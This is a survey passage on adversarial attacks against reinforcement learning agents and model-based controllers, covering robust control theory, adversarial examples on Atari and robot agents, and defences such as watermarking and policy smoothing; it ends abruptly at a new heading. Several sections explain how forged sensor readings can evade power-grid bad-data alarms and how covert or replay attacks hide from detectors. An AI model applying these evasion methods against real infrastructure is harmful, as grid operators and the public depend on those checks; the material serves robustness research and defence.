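# Attacks that alter the dynamics of reinforcement learning agents, and attacks that forge the inputs of model-based controllers

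## How agents and controllers decide, and what an attacker can change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. In model-based control, an engineer writes equations for how a system behaves, and a controller uses them to choose its actions. Robots, cars and power equipment use both methods, and both can fail when someone deliberately interferes with them. A dynamics attack changes what physically happens to an agent, or what happens to it in simulation, by pushing it, tampering with its motors or altering the simulator's physics. From 2017, researchers trained artificial adversaries to carry out these attacks, mostly to make agents more robust. An attacker may also falsify a number that a controller uses to plan, without touching the physical system. Li, Topcu and Chinchali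 (2022), in *Adversarial Examples for Model-Based Control*, carried out a forecast attack of this kind by forging the electricity demand forecast used by a battery controller.

### The decision problem

The usual mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step, the environment starts in a state s, the agent takes an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives a reward R(s, a, s′). The transition function T(s′|s, a), also called "the dynamics", gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that the current state and action contain everything relevant to predicting the next state. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) illustrates these terms with a self-driving car. The state includes the positions of other road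 users and the colour of the traffic lights, turning right is an action, and the car earns a positive reward for getting closer to its destination and a negative one for hitting a guardrail.

A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks its action. "Stop whenever the light is red" is a fragment of one. To judge a policy, one adds up the rewards it collects, usually shrinking later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The value V(s) of a state is the total that the agent can expect from there on if it keeps to its policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

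V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ T(s′|s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

The value of a state is the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible actions and next states. Because the transition function T appears in this equation for every state, a lasting change to the dynamics can make all of an agent's learned values wrong at once.

Real agents rarely have direct access to the state. A car, for example, relies on cameras and a GPS receiver, which can be wrong. A partially observable MDP adds an observation function O(o|s), the probability of receiving observation o when the true state is s, and the policy chooses actions based on o. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) bases its classification of attacks on this version because it gives an attacker two separate functions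 to corrupt, the observation function O and the transition function T, which determines how the state changes.

### A battery, and two ways to control it

A model-based controller has equations for the transition function from the start. Control engineers usually count costs to keep low where reinforcement learning researchers count rewards to keep high, but the underlying problem is the same. The battery in Li and colleagues' experiments is about the smallest system that shows how such a controller works:

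x(t+1) = x(t) − u(t) + S(t)

Here x is the stored energy relative to the operator's target of half-full, so x = 0 at the target. The controller chooses u. The demand S is an external input that affects the battery but that the controller cannot influence. The penalty at each step is x² + u². The x² term penalizes straying from half-full, because a half-full battery leaves the operator free to switch between markets, and the u² term penalizes wear. In the experiment on real electricity data, the battery starts at x = 1 and runs for 120 hourly steps.

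The signs look odd because, taken literally, a positive demand fills the battery and a positive action drains it. They make sense if x is the shortfall below half-full and u is charging. The cost squares both x and u, so the mathematics is the same either way.

Linear dynamics with a quadratic cost have an exact solution, the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the general method. For dynamics x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) and a cost of Qx² + Ru² per step, the best action is a multiple of the state, u = −Kx. The method finds K by working backwards from the final step, updating a number P such that Px² is the lowest possible remaining cost from state x. For the battery without demand, each backward step replaces P with 1 + P/(1+P). Starting from P = 1 at the end, the values run 1.5, 1.6, 1.615 and settle at 1.618. The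 action settles at u = 0.618x, so the controller removes about 62% of any excess each hour.

A forecast of demand adds a term to the dynamics, and the same backward calculation then gives, far from the end of the period,

u(t) = 0.618 [ x(t) + S(t) + 0.382 S(t+1) + 0.146 S(t+2) + … ]

Each later hour of forecast demand has 0.382 times the weight of the hour before it. The formula uses a current reading and the demand forecast, and contains no check on either.

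Real batteries also have limited capacity and charging speed, which the LQR formula doesn't account for. Model predictive control (MPC) can handle these limits. At each step, the controller solves an optimisation problem over a finite horizon with the limits as constraints, applies only the first action of the plan, then measures the state and plans again. Gammelli and colleagues trace the method to chemical engineering in the 1970s, where processes were slow enough for the computers of the time to keep up.

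### Fixed plans and feedback

A fixed plan is a list of actions that a controller works out once and then carries out whatever happens. A feedback policy chooses each action based on the latest state. The two produce identical behaviour if the model is exact, the state is known perfectly and there are no disturbances. Gammelli and colleagues show how they differ with the example of a robot crossing a grid. When wind pushes the robot off its path, the fixed list of moves no longer leads to the goal, but the feedback policy still reaches it because it specifies a move for every square.

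Suppose the battery is at its target, the forecast shows no demand, and one unit of demand arrives in the first hour. The fixed plan was to do nothing, so the battery stays one unit off target for the remaining 120 steps, for a total cost of 120. Feedback corrects the error within a few hours, for a total cost of about 1.6.

MPC is hard to classify as open-loop or closed-loop. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it "open loop planning" because each plan commits to future actions without knowing the future states. Gammelli and colleagues describe it as a way of getting closed-loop behaviour from repeated open-loop plans. Both are right, but an attacker faces the sequence of first actions from successive plans, and those actions depend on feedback. Li and colleagues, by contrast, derive all 120 actions from the starting state and the forecast alone. Their diagram shows the controller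 observing the battery at every step, but the formula they attack is a fixed plan, which affects how much damage a forged forecast can do.

### Once round the loop

Each hour, a sensor reads the battery, a forecast arrives, the controller chooses an action, the equipment carries it out, and the battery moves to its next state. An attacker can interfere with any of these steps. Schott and colleagues classify attacks by which function of the partially observable MDP they change.

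One kind of attack targets the observation function. It changes what the agent perceives before it decides, but not the world itself. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from a wrong GPS position and drives into a wall.

On the other side is the transition function, which an attacker can alter in four ways. Schott and colleagues illustrate them all with an autonomous car in traffic:

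- **Transition.** The car decides to change lanes, and the surrounding vehicles alter their speed during the manoeuvre, so the same action leads to a different traffic situation.
- **Current state.** The car decides to change lanes, and the attacker moves the nearby vehicles after the decision but before the manoeuvre begins. The car carries out an action it chose for a situation that no longer exists.
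- **Next state.** The car completes the lane change, and the attacker moves the surrounding vehicles before the next decision. The car sees the new situation correctly and can respond to it.
- **Executed action.** The car chooses a steering angle α, and the wheels turn by α + ε.

A researcher can change an observation or an action in almost any simulator, because this only requires editing a vector as it passes between components. The other three attacks require a way to change something inside the environment itself. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from January 2026, still uses the same division into observation attacks and dynamics attacks.

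All five attacks have counterparts in the battery. Suppose the battery is at its target with no demand coming, the attacker makes a single one-unit change, and the feedback rule u = 0.618x determines the response.

| What the attacker changes | What happens in the battery | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The sensor shows x = 1 while x is really 0 | 1.0 |
| Transition | One unit enters that the equation does not contain | 1.6 |
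| Current state | x jumps to 1 after the controller has chosen u = 0 | 2.6 |
| Next state | x jumps to 1 just before the next reading | 1.6 |
| Executed action | The controller chooses u = 0, the equipment delivers u = −1 | 2.6 |

All four dynamics attacks leave the battery at x = 1 at its next reading, because the equation only adds its terms. They differ only in the harm they do along the way. A jump in the current state leaves the battery off target for an extra hour, while a changed action wears it through an unwanted charge. In traffic, the attacks would differ much more. A wrong steering angle cannot cause everything that a swerving lorry can, and Schott and colleagues note that action attacks therefore have a narrower reach.

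They also argue that the two sides of the scheme differ in kind, because an observation attack affects the future only if it changes a decision, whereas a dynamics attack affects the whole later trajectory even when it lasts a single step. Both points are correct, but the second can mislead, because a long effect need not be a large one. Feedback shrinks the battery's displacement to 38% of its original size after one hour, 15% after two and 6% after three. A false reading that changes the decision also causes a real displacement, which fades at the same rate.

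### Two meanings of "state perturbation"

Much of the literature calls an observation attack a "state perturbation". Zhang and colleagues use the phrase for a false reading that leaves the true state unchanged. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it the same way, with the agent acting on the false state while the true state determines the transition. So does *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), where any loss comes from the agent choosing a poor action. For Schott and colleagues, perturbing the state means changing the true state. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, group false observations and tampering with the environment's transitions as attacks on "the state space".

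Confusing a false reading with a real displacement gives the wrong answer even in the battery example. With feedback, a false reading of one unit adds 1.0 to the control cost, because the controller discharges 0.618 units unnecessarily and then has to replace them. A real displacement of one unit, correctly read, adds 1.6. If the controller is following a fixed plan, a false reading after planning has no effect because the controller no longer uses readings, while a real displacement remains to the end. "Observation attack" is the safer term for a false reading.

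Perturbation budgets with the same numerical value can allow attacks of very different sizes. Researchers set these budgets because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, an attacker who can change a state without limit makes the problem trivial. For observation attacks, the budget is commonly a limit ε on how far any one component of the observation may move at each step. Li and colleagues instead give their attacker one allowance δ for the entire forecast, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. With δ = 1 over 120 hours, the attacker may shift a single hour by one unit or every hour by about 0.09. A limit of ε = 1 in each hour would permit a total of about 11 on the same measure.

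### What is altered, what the attacker knows, and who the victim is

Li and colleagues distinguish their work from attacks that "affect the dynamics of a reinforcement learning (RL) agent" because theirs exploits the structure of a model-based control task to attack its timeseries inputs. The contrast describes their paper fairly, but it combines three differences that can vary separately: what the attacker alters, what knowledge the attacker uses, and what kind of victim is attacked. An attacker could falsify the sensor of an LQR controller or physically push a robot that runs on MPC, with or without knowing the victim's equations. Even the five works that Li and colleagues cite as attacks on an agent's dynamics include one on linear quadratic systems, which is the LQR setting, and one on corrupting training data.

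A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the victim. For a neural network, this includes the parameters, from which the attacker can compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most changes the output. For a model-based controller, it includes the equations and the cost function. A black-box attacker lacks access to the internals, but definitions vary. Demontis and colleagues reserve the term for an attacker who knows nothing about the system and call everything in between gray-box, while Schott and colleagues allow a black-box attacker to query the agent, observe its behaviour, and train a substitute to practise on. White-box access is often unrealistic, as Demontis and colleagues concede, but it gives the designer a worst case to test against.

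*Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) treats reinforcement learning and model predictive control (MPC) as different ways of solving the same Markov decision process. Reinforcement learning stores its solution as an explicit function from states to actions, usually a trained neural network. MPC stores a model and a cost function, and computes its actions while running. An attacker of a learned policy looks for inputs for which the function gives bad actions. An attacker of MPC can change the problem the optimiser is given, so that the controller acts badly even if it solves that problem perfectly. The distinction between the two methods is not sharp, since some agents learn a model of the world and then plan with it.

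### Attacks during training

The attacks described so far target a victim whose policy or equations are already in place. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data or environment from which the victim learns. Demontis and colleagues give the example of a car that drives normally until it meets a stop sign with a yellow sticker, a trigger that an attacker planted in its training data. Adversarial training also exposes the agent to attacks during training, but the designer supplies them so that the agent learns to withstand them.

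The timing of an attack doesn't determine what it alters. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) describes several ways to poison an agent's training so that it learns a false transition function. The attacker can change a parameter of the training environment, which alters its dynamics. The attacker can also leave the environment unchanged and shuffle the labels of the states that the agent observes. The paper treats both as attacks on the transition function, although the second alters only the agent's observations.

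## Up to 2016: disturbance as an opponent, and false sensor data in control systems

Control engineers began treating disturbances as an opponent in the 1960s because they wanted controllers that would keep working when the weather, the load or the errors in their own equations were worse than expected. Security researchers later studied deliberate attacks, in which an intruder forges a system's sensor readings and uses the system's equations to hide the forgery.

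### A game against the disturbance

As Başar and Bernhard recount in *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs* (2008), the main design methods of the 1960s and early 1970s either allowed for small errors in the model or described disturbances as Gaussian noise. Some researchers instead tried to minimise the cost function under the worst possible disturbance, and took the name "minimax controller" from statistics. This problem is a dynamic game because a controller acts repeatedly on new information. The theory of such games was not yet developed enough to provide a general method, but H-infinity control, developed from the 1980s, later did.

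The method adds a disturbance w to the linear dynamics, with D setting how it enters:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + Dw(t)

The engineer wants a guarantee that, starting from the target, the total cost never exceeds λ times the total squared disturbance. If the cost divided by Σw² is at most λ for every disturbance, then the cost minus λΣw² is at most zero for every disturbance. *Distributional robustness in minimax linear quadratic control with Wasserstein distance* (2021) uses this step to turn the guarantee into a game:

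min over policies π, max over disturbances w: Σₜ [ Qx(t)² + Ru(t)² − λw(t)² ]

The opponent gains whatever the controller loses, minus a penalty of λ for each unit of squared disturbance. Control papers usually write this penalty as γ². *On the Regret of H∞ Control* (2022) gives the solution. If λ is high enough, the game has a saddle point, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing its own, and the game's value is a quadratic function of the starting state, as in LQR. The H-infinity controller is the controller's strategy at the lowest λ for which a solution exists.

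With an opponent, the battery's equation becomes x(t+1) = x(t) − u(t) + w(t), and each backward step of the calculation replaces P with 1 + P/(1 + P(1 − 1/λ)). When λ is very large, the opponent's best choice is to do nothing, and the controller uses the LQR rule u = 0.618x again. At λ = 4 the rule is u = 0.758x. At λ = 2 it is u = x, so the controller removes the whole deviation within the hour. Below 2 there is no solution, because the opponent can increase its objective without limit.

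For a single one-unit push, the H-infinity rule, which is designed for the worst case, has a cost of 2.0, about a quarter more than LQR's 1.6. If the push comes every hour, the H-infinity rule's cost is 2.0 an hour, about 44% lower than LQR's 3.6. LQR's cost is higher in this case because it lets the battery settle 1.6 units off target.

The same game covers errors in the model. Suppose, as an exaggerated example, that any deviation in the real battery grows by 70% an hour and the controller's equation omits this growth. The missing 0.7x acts as a disturbance that depends on the state. Under LQR the deviation grows by about 8% an hour, since 1.7 − 0.618 = 1.082. Under the H-infinity rule it shrinks by 30% an hour. The small gain theorem gives a general guarantee: if the controlled system amplifies disturbances by at most a factor g, it remains stable under any stable modelling error that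 amplifies by less than 1/g. For the H-infinity battery g is √2, so the guarantee covers errors that amplify by less than about 0.707.

### A disturber that learns

Morimoto and Doya brought this game into reinforcement learning in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a conference paper whose journal version appeared in 2005. They added a bonus of λw² to the reward, so the agent earns more for coping with a larger disturbance w. The agent maximises the discounted total reward, and an opponent they called the disturber minimises it.

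The program has three learned parts. A critic estimates the value of each state, an actor sets the control force, and a disturber sets a disturbing force. The actor and the disturber each add a little random noise to their force. When the outcome is better than the critic's estimate, the actor shifts towards the force it just applied and the disturber shifts away from the one it applied. When the outcome is worse, both shift in the opposite direction.

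Morimoto and Doya tested the idea on a simulated pendulum one metre long. Near the upright position the pendulum is almost linear, so the H-infinity equations give exact solutions for the value function, actor and disturber. The learned value function converged to its exact solution, and the actor and disturber came close to theirs, although learning started from a controller that already kept the pendulum stable. In a harder task, the controller had to swing the pendulum up from below. The researchers trained a robust and an ordinary controller with a weight of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01, then tested both with 3 kg and 0.3. The robust controller still swung the pendulum up, but the ordinary one failed. On the original pendulum, the ordinary controller needed fewer swings.

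The comparison covers only one altered pendulum, so it is weak evidence of general robustness. Later work still used the idea, however. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, the 2017 paper that began the modern work on trained adversaries, also credits control methods for the view that modelling errors act as extra forces. Researchers later returned to the linear quadratic game to study when such training is stable.

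### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

In many decision problems there is no force to add, only a table of transition probabilities that someone has estimated from data. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, which reached a journal in 2005, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, replaced each estimated distribution with a set P(s, a) of plausible ones. An imaginary adversary picks the worst member of the set, which gives a robust version of the Bellman equation:

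V(s) = maxₐ min over p in P(s, a): Σₛ′ p(s′) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

The size of the set serves as the perturbation budget and depends on the amount of data. Iyengar includes every distribution within a statistical distance of the estimate that is inversely proportional to the number of observations. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 6, or a gamble worth 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the gamble has succeeded in 28 of 40 trials, its estimated value is 7. But at 95% confidence the set includes success rates as low as about 55%, so the gamble's worst-case value is only about 5.5 and the robust agent takes the safe action. After 280 successes in 400 trials, the lowest success rate in the set is about 65%, so the worst-case value rises to about 6.5 and the agent takes the gamble.

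The adversary in this theory is very strong because it knows the agent's policy before it chooses, and its choice for one state and action never restricts its later choices. Iyengar calls the second condition rectangularity. On a racetrack, the adversary could make one corner icy and the next one dry, then swap them on the following lap. Without a condition like rectangularity, the equation can't be solved backwards one step at a time.

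Iyengar concedes that this is often inaccurate, because the real probabilities may be unknown but fixed. He proves that for an agent that always applies the same rule in the same state, letting the probabilities change makes no difference over an infinite horizon with discounting. An agent that can adapt might exploit fixed probabilities, but the robust equation does not account for this.

The stronger adversary appeals to Nilim and El Ghaoui because it makes the problem easy to compute. Over a finite horizon, the game with fixed transition probabilities seems hard to solve. If nature may change the probabilities at every step, a recursion solves the game, and the result is an upper limit on the cost when they are fixed. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, a shorter account of the same work, they found that robustness multiplies the computing time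 by only a logarithmic factor. They also showed that the value of this game is the same whether the controller or nature moves first.

### False readings that pass the check

All these opponents change the system's actual behavior, which the controller measures correctly. An intruder may find it easier to change the measurements. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011), expanded from their 2009 paper, showed how to do this without triggering the usual alarm for bad data.

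A grid's control centre estimates the state of the network from many meters, which overlap and contain small errors. In the linearised model that engineers often use, the readings z depend on the state x through a known measurement matrix H, plus errors e:

z = Hx + e

The estimator picks the state x̂ that fits the readings best, giving more weight to more accurate meters:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

It then computes the residual z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the actual readings and those the estimated state would produce. If the size of the residual exceeds a threshold τ, the system raises an alarm. Engineers set τ to give an acceptable rate of false alarms.

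Now suppose an attacker adds a vector a = Hc to the readings, where c is any error the attacker wants in the estimate. Putting z + Hc into the formula moves the estimate from x̂ to x̂ + c. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is exactly the old one. The forged readings are those that the meters would have shown if the state really had moved by c, so they agree with one another as well as the true readings did.

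For example, two meters that measure the same quantity read 10.1 and 9.9. The estimate is their average, 10, the residual has size 0.14, and the alarm threshold is 0.5. Adding 2 to the first meter alone moves the estimate to 11, but raises the residual to 1.56 and triggers the alarm. Adding 2 to both meters moves the estimate to 12 and leaves the residual at 0.14. If the second meter instead reads twice the quantity, the attacker must add 2 to the first and 4 to the second to leave the residual unchanged. Adding 2 to each would trigger the alarm, so the attacker has to know H.

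The attacker in this example needs both meters, but in a large grid a small fraction of the meters can be enough. Liu and colleagues simulated standard test networks, the largest with 300 buses, or junctions, and 1,122 meters. In that network, the attacker usually needed only 10 meters to insert a chosen error into one state variable. Small attacks are easier to find in real grids because most entries of H are zero. In one test on the same network, a search on an ordinary PC took about 110 milliseconds to find a workable attack that used at most four meters.

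Liu and colleagues acknowledge practical limits to the attack. The layout of a grid changes with maintenance and breakdowns, and usually only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are in protected substations. The proof also depends on the linearised model, which becomes less accurate for large grids, and an experienced operator might notice a problem that the residual test misses.

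The damage depends on how the controller uses the estimate. If the battery's controller receives a reading that is always one unit too high, the rule u = 0.618x drives the reading to zero and holds the real battery one unit below its target. The feedback, working as designed, maintains this error, which adds 1 to the cost every hour until the attack ends.

### How much the attacker must know

Attackers who can also reach the actuators have other ways to stay hidden. A replay attack requires almost no knowledge of the plant (the system under control). The attacker records readings while the plant runs steadily, then plays them back while doing something harmful. In a covert attack, the attacker alters the control signal, calculates how the plant will respond, and subtracts that response from the readings. This requires an accurate model of the plant and access to both actuators and sensors.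 A zero-dynamics attack requires access only to the actuators. The attacker uses the plant's equations to find inputs that change its internal state but not its measurements. For example, if a single meter measures the combined charge of two batteries, an attacker could charge one while draining the other at the same rate.

One might conclude that any sophisticated attacker needs the model. Earlier researchers had already weakened this requirement by estimating the necessary structure from recorded data, usually on the assumption that the plant is linear. Luo, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Model-free False Data Injection Attack in Networked Control Systems*, dropped that assumption too. Their attacker wants the plant's output y to follow a chosen path ȳ and solves

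minimise ‖y − ȳ‖ + θᵀQθ, subject to θᵀθ ≤ R

where θ is the injected signal, R limits its energy, and Q sets how much the attacker cares about saving energy. The attacker cannot compute a gradient without a model, so it estimates one by experiment. At each step it adds a small random probe to the signal, measures the output, and compares the objective with its previous value. If the objective fell, the signal moves in the direction of the probe, and if it rose, the signal moves the opposite way. The attacker then scales the signal back if it exceeds the energy limit.

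Luo and colleagues prove that, without noise, the average gap between this attack and the best possible one shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. With noise, their upper bound on the gap stays above zero. Both results assume a plant that is stable before the attack and settles quickly after each change. In simulations of a small linear plant, the gap fell to about 0.02 for a fixed target and stayed below 0.11 for a slowly moving one. The runs with noise lasted 40,000 steps, which would take more than four years on a battery controlled hourly but could take minutes on a machine with a fast control loop.

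The result shows that an attacker can steer a system without knowing its equations, but not that the attacker can do so unnoticed. The main method does not account for detectors. To evade a detector, Luo and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how it works, and they leave attacks designed around specific detectors to future research. They call their attack "false data injection", but the injected signal enters the equation for the next state and so changes the plant's actual state. This makes it a dynamics attack, unlike Liu and colleagues' observation attack.

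### What defenders do with the same model

Defenders have the equations too, so they can check readings over time as well as against each other. If the battery's model predicts a reading of 0.4 and the meter shows 2.4, something is wrong even if a second meter agrees. An attacker who knows the model can add the error gradually, so that each step looks like noise.

Hosseinzadeh and Sinopoli (2021), in *Active Attack Detection and Control in Constrained Cyber-Physical Systems*, call such checks passive because they only analyse the data the system already produces. An active defender changes the control signal to make attacks easier to detect. In watermarking, the controller adds a small random signal that the attacker doesn't know, then looks for its effect in the readings. A replayed recording contains the effect of an old watermark, so it fails the test. A covert attack can still pass, because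 it subtracts only the attacker's effect from the readings and leaves the response to the watermark in place.

Watermarking raises the control cost even when no one attacks. On the battery under LQR, a random charge with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds about 0.026 to the hourly cost. A standard deviation of 0.5 adds about 0.65, but the larger signal is easier to detect among the noise. Hosseinzadeh and Sinopoli note that the extra randomness also forces a controller to stay further from its safety limits. For the case where an attacker blocks commands to some actuators, they propose choosing a control signal that both controls the system and helps detect the attack. Their detector runs one estimator for each possible combination of blocked actuators and picks the one that best fits the readings. The number of combinations doubles with each actuator, so ten actuators would need 1,024 estimators.

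A defender can also limit the harm without first identifying the attack. *LQG Reference Tracking with Safety and Reachability Guarantees* (Li, Niu and Clark, 2021) starts from a list of sensor groups that an attacker might control. For each group, the controller estimates the state without those sensors and works out the best action. It then chooses an action within a fixed distance of all these best actions. One of the estimates ignores every forged reading, so the chosen action is always within that distance of one based only on genuine readings. The paper uses this limit to guarantee that the system stays out of unsafe states with a chosen probability.

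The guarantee holds only if the list includes the true set of compromised sensors and the remaining sensors are enough to determine the state. In the two-meter example above, an attacker who controls both meters defeats the guarantee. Even if only one meter is forged, the two estimates may be so far apart that no action is close to both, and the controller then needs another procedure to decide which estimate to drop. A larger permitted distance improves control when there is no attack but gives an attacker more room to interfere.

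## From 2017: attacks on what the agent observes

Liu and colleagues needed the matrix that links a power grid's state to its meters to forge the meter readings, but an attacker of a neural network can use the network's gradient instead. Image recognition researchers had found by 2014 that a tiny, carefully chosen change to a picture can make a network misclassify it, even when people see no difference. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that such altered pictures, called adversarial examples, also work on agents that play video games from raw images.

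### A small step in the worst direction

Huang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which is easiest to follow for a linear function g(x) = wᵀx of an image x. If the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, the largest increase in g comes from moving every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The output then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With tens of thousands of pixels, that rise can be large even when ε is too small to see. A neural network isn't linear, but it is often close enough to linear over short distances for the same step to work:

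η = ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the change to the image, θ the network's parameters, y its output, and J a loss that the attacker wants to raise. In image recognition, J measures the error against the correct label. A game has no correct label for each frame, so Huang and colleagues assumed that the agent's preferred action was correct. Raising J then moves the policy away from that action.

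They trained agents on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with three algorithms. DQN estimates the value of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate, while TRPO and A3C train a policy directly. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. All three kinds of agent were vulnerable, and DQN agents were the most vulnerable.

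A change of 0.001 is smaller than the steps of an 8-bit image, which are about 0.004, so saving the frame as an ordinary image file would erase it. An attacker would have to alter the numbers on their way into the network. Larger changes to fewer pixels avoid this limit. Each agent saw four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, so changing each by 0.001 adds up to enough to turn about 28 black pixels white. Concentrating the change this way did the most damage for a given ε. In one Pong frame, it drew a fake ball below the real one.

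Huang and colleagues also tested attackers with no access to the victim's network. These attackers trained their own agent on the same game, computed the perturbation for that agent and used it on the victim. The attack worked less well when the two agents were trained with different algorithms than when only their random initializations differed, but it still lowered scores significantly in most games. Researchers still use versions of the method as a baseline.

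*Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared random noise with adversarial perturbations. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected a Pong agent, while a gradient step of 0.001 defeated it, so the direction of the change mattered far more than its size. Further training on perturbed frames made the agent resistant to this attack, even when the perturbations were larger than those it had trained on, but Kos and Song warned that slower, more thorough attacks might still succeed.

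### Choosing the moment

In Pong, a wrong move costs nothing while the ball is far from the paddle. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used this to attack less often and so lower the risk of detection. Their attacker measures how strongly the agent prefers its best action to its worst:

c(s) = maxₐ π(a|s) − minₐ π(a|s)

When c(s) exceeds a threshold, the attacker alters the frame so that the agent takes the action it ranks lowest. In five Atari games, attacking about 25% of the time steps did as much damage as attacking all of them.

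Kos and Song used the victim's estimate of future reward to time their attacks. Perturbing about 120 frames per episode this way did much more harm than perturbing every tenth frame, which came to about 125 frames. They also found that an attacker could compute one perturbation and reuse it for the next nine frames without weakening the attack, which helps when there is too little time to compute a gradient for every frame.

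Timing matters in these games because the harm is concentrated in a few moments, which is not true of the battery. Far from the end of the period, a false reading of a given size adds the same cost at any hour, whether the reading is too high or too low.

### Luring the agent to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues' second attack, the enchanting attack, is meant to bring the agent to a state the attacker has chosen. The attacker first trains a video prediction model that takes the current frame and a sequence of actions and predicts the resulting frame. The attacker then samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted final frames are closest to the target, and samples again from sequences like those. To carry out the resulting plan, the attacker forges the current frame so that the agent takes the plan's first action, then observes the real result and plans again.

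This is model predictive control with the victim as the actuator. The attacker needs information about the victim to forge the frames, but not to build the prediction model. In three of the five games, the attack reached its target more than 70% of the time when the target was up to about 40 steps away. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the video model predicted less accurately. Lin and colleagues generated the targets by playing random actions from the same starting point, so every target was reachable but not necessarily harmful. The experiment shows that an attacker can steer an agent, but it doesn't measure how easily an attacker can steer one into harmful states.

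### The victim as part of the environment

These attackers relied on rules of thumb. Zhang and colleagues asked what the best possible observation attack would be. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process adds to an ordinary MDP a set B(s) of false observations that the attacker may show when the true state is s. If the victim's policy π is fixed, its value under the strongest attack satisfies

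V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s): Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ T(s′|s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

The policy receives the false observation ŝ, but the dynamics and the reward depend on the true state s. Repeatedly applying the equation from any starting guess converges to the right values.

The attacker is therefore solving an MDP. Its state is s, its action is the choice of ŝ, and its reward is the victim's loss. Its transition function is Σₐ π(a|ŝ) T(s′|s, a), which contains the victim's policy, so the victim is part of the attacker's environment. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train such an attacker, and Zhang and Chen's group trained one this way in 2021. The attacker can only cause actions that the policy would take somewhere in B(s), so it gains nothing if the policy acts the same way throughout that set.

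A toy environment with three states shows how much damage the attacker can do. In each state, one of two actions earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. Without an attacker, the best policy always picks the rewarded action. An attacker that can show the agent a wrong state at every step can make this policy always choose the wrong action and earn nothing. An agent that ignores its observations and picks actions by coin toss still earns an average reward of 0.5 per step.

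The defender's problem is harder than the attacker's. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one, but Zhang and colleagues prove that this can fail under observation attacks. Sometimes no policy is best in every state, because protecting the agent in one state exposes it in another. They also prove that the largest loss in value is at most

2 [ 1 + γ/(1−γ)² ] × (largest reward) × (largest change in action probabilities within B(s))

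At γ = 0.99 the constant is about 19,800 times the largest reward. Since the loss cannot exceed 200 times the largest reward, the bound is informative only when the action probabilities change by less than about 1%. The bound's practical use is to guide training. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty on how much the policy's actions can change within B(s), which makes the policy smoother.

To test the result, they designed two attacks on simulated robots. The maximal action difference attack finds the false observation that changes the action most, whatever the consequences. The robust Sarsa attack estimates from the victim's behavior how good each action is in each state, then searches for the false observation that leads to the worst action. On Hopper, a one-legged robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator, an ordinary agent scored 3,168 without an attack and 2,915 under random noise. The maximal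 action difference attack reduced its score to 1,505, and a combination of the two attacks reduced it to 734.

The table gives each agent's average score before and after the strongest attack that Zhang and colleagues tried on it. They trained the robots with PPO, a common algorithm for training policies, and the game-playing agents with DQN.

| Task | Budget ε | Ordinary agent | Ordinary, attacked | Smoothed agent | Smoothed, attacked |
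|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |
| Pong | 1/255 | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 |
| RoadRunner | 1/255 | 45,534 | 0 | 44,638 | 44,678 |

Simply attacking the agent during training worked badly. A Hopper agent attacked in half of its training steps scored only 174 even when nobody attacked it afterwards. Smoothing avoided this collapse. In Pong, a mathematical check guaranteed that no change within the budget could alter any of the smoothed agent's actions. In RoadRunner, the check gave this guarantee for only 47.5% of actions, so the agent's high score there depends partly on the attacks being too weak to find changes that would alter the others.

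### Learning the dynamics in order to attack

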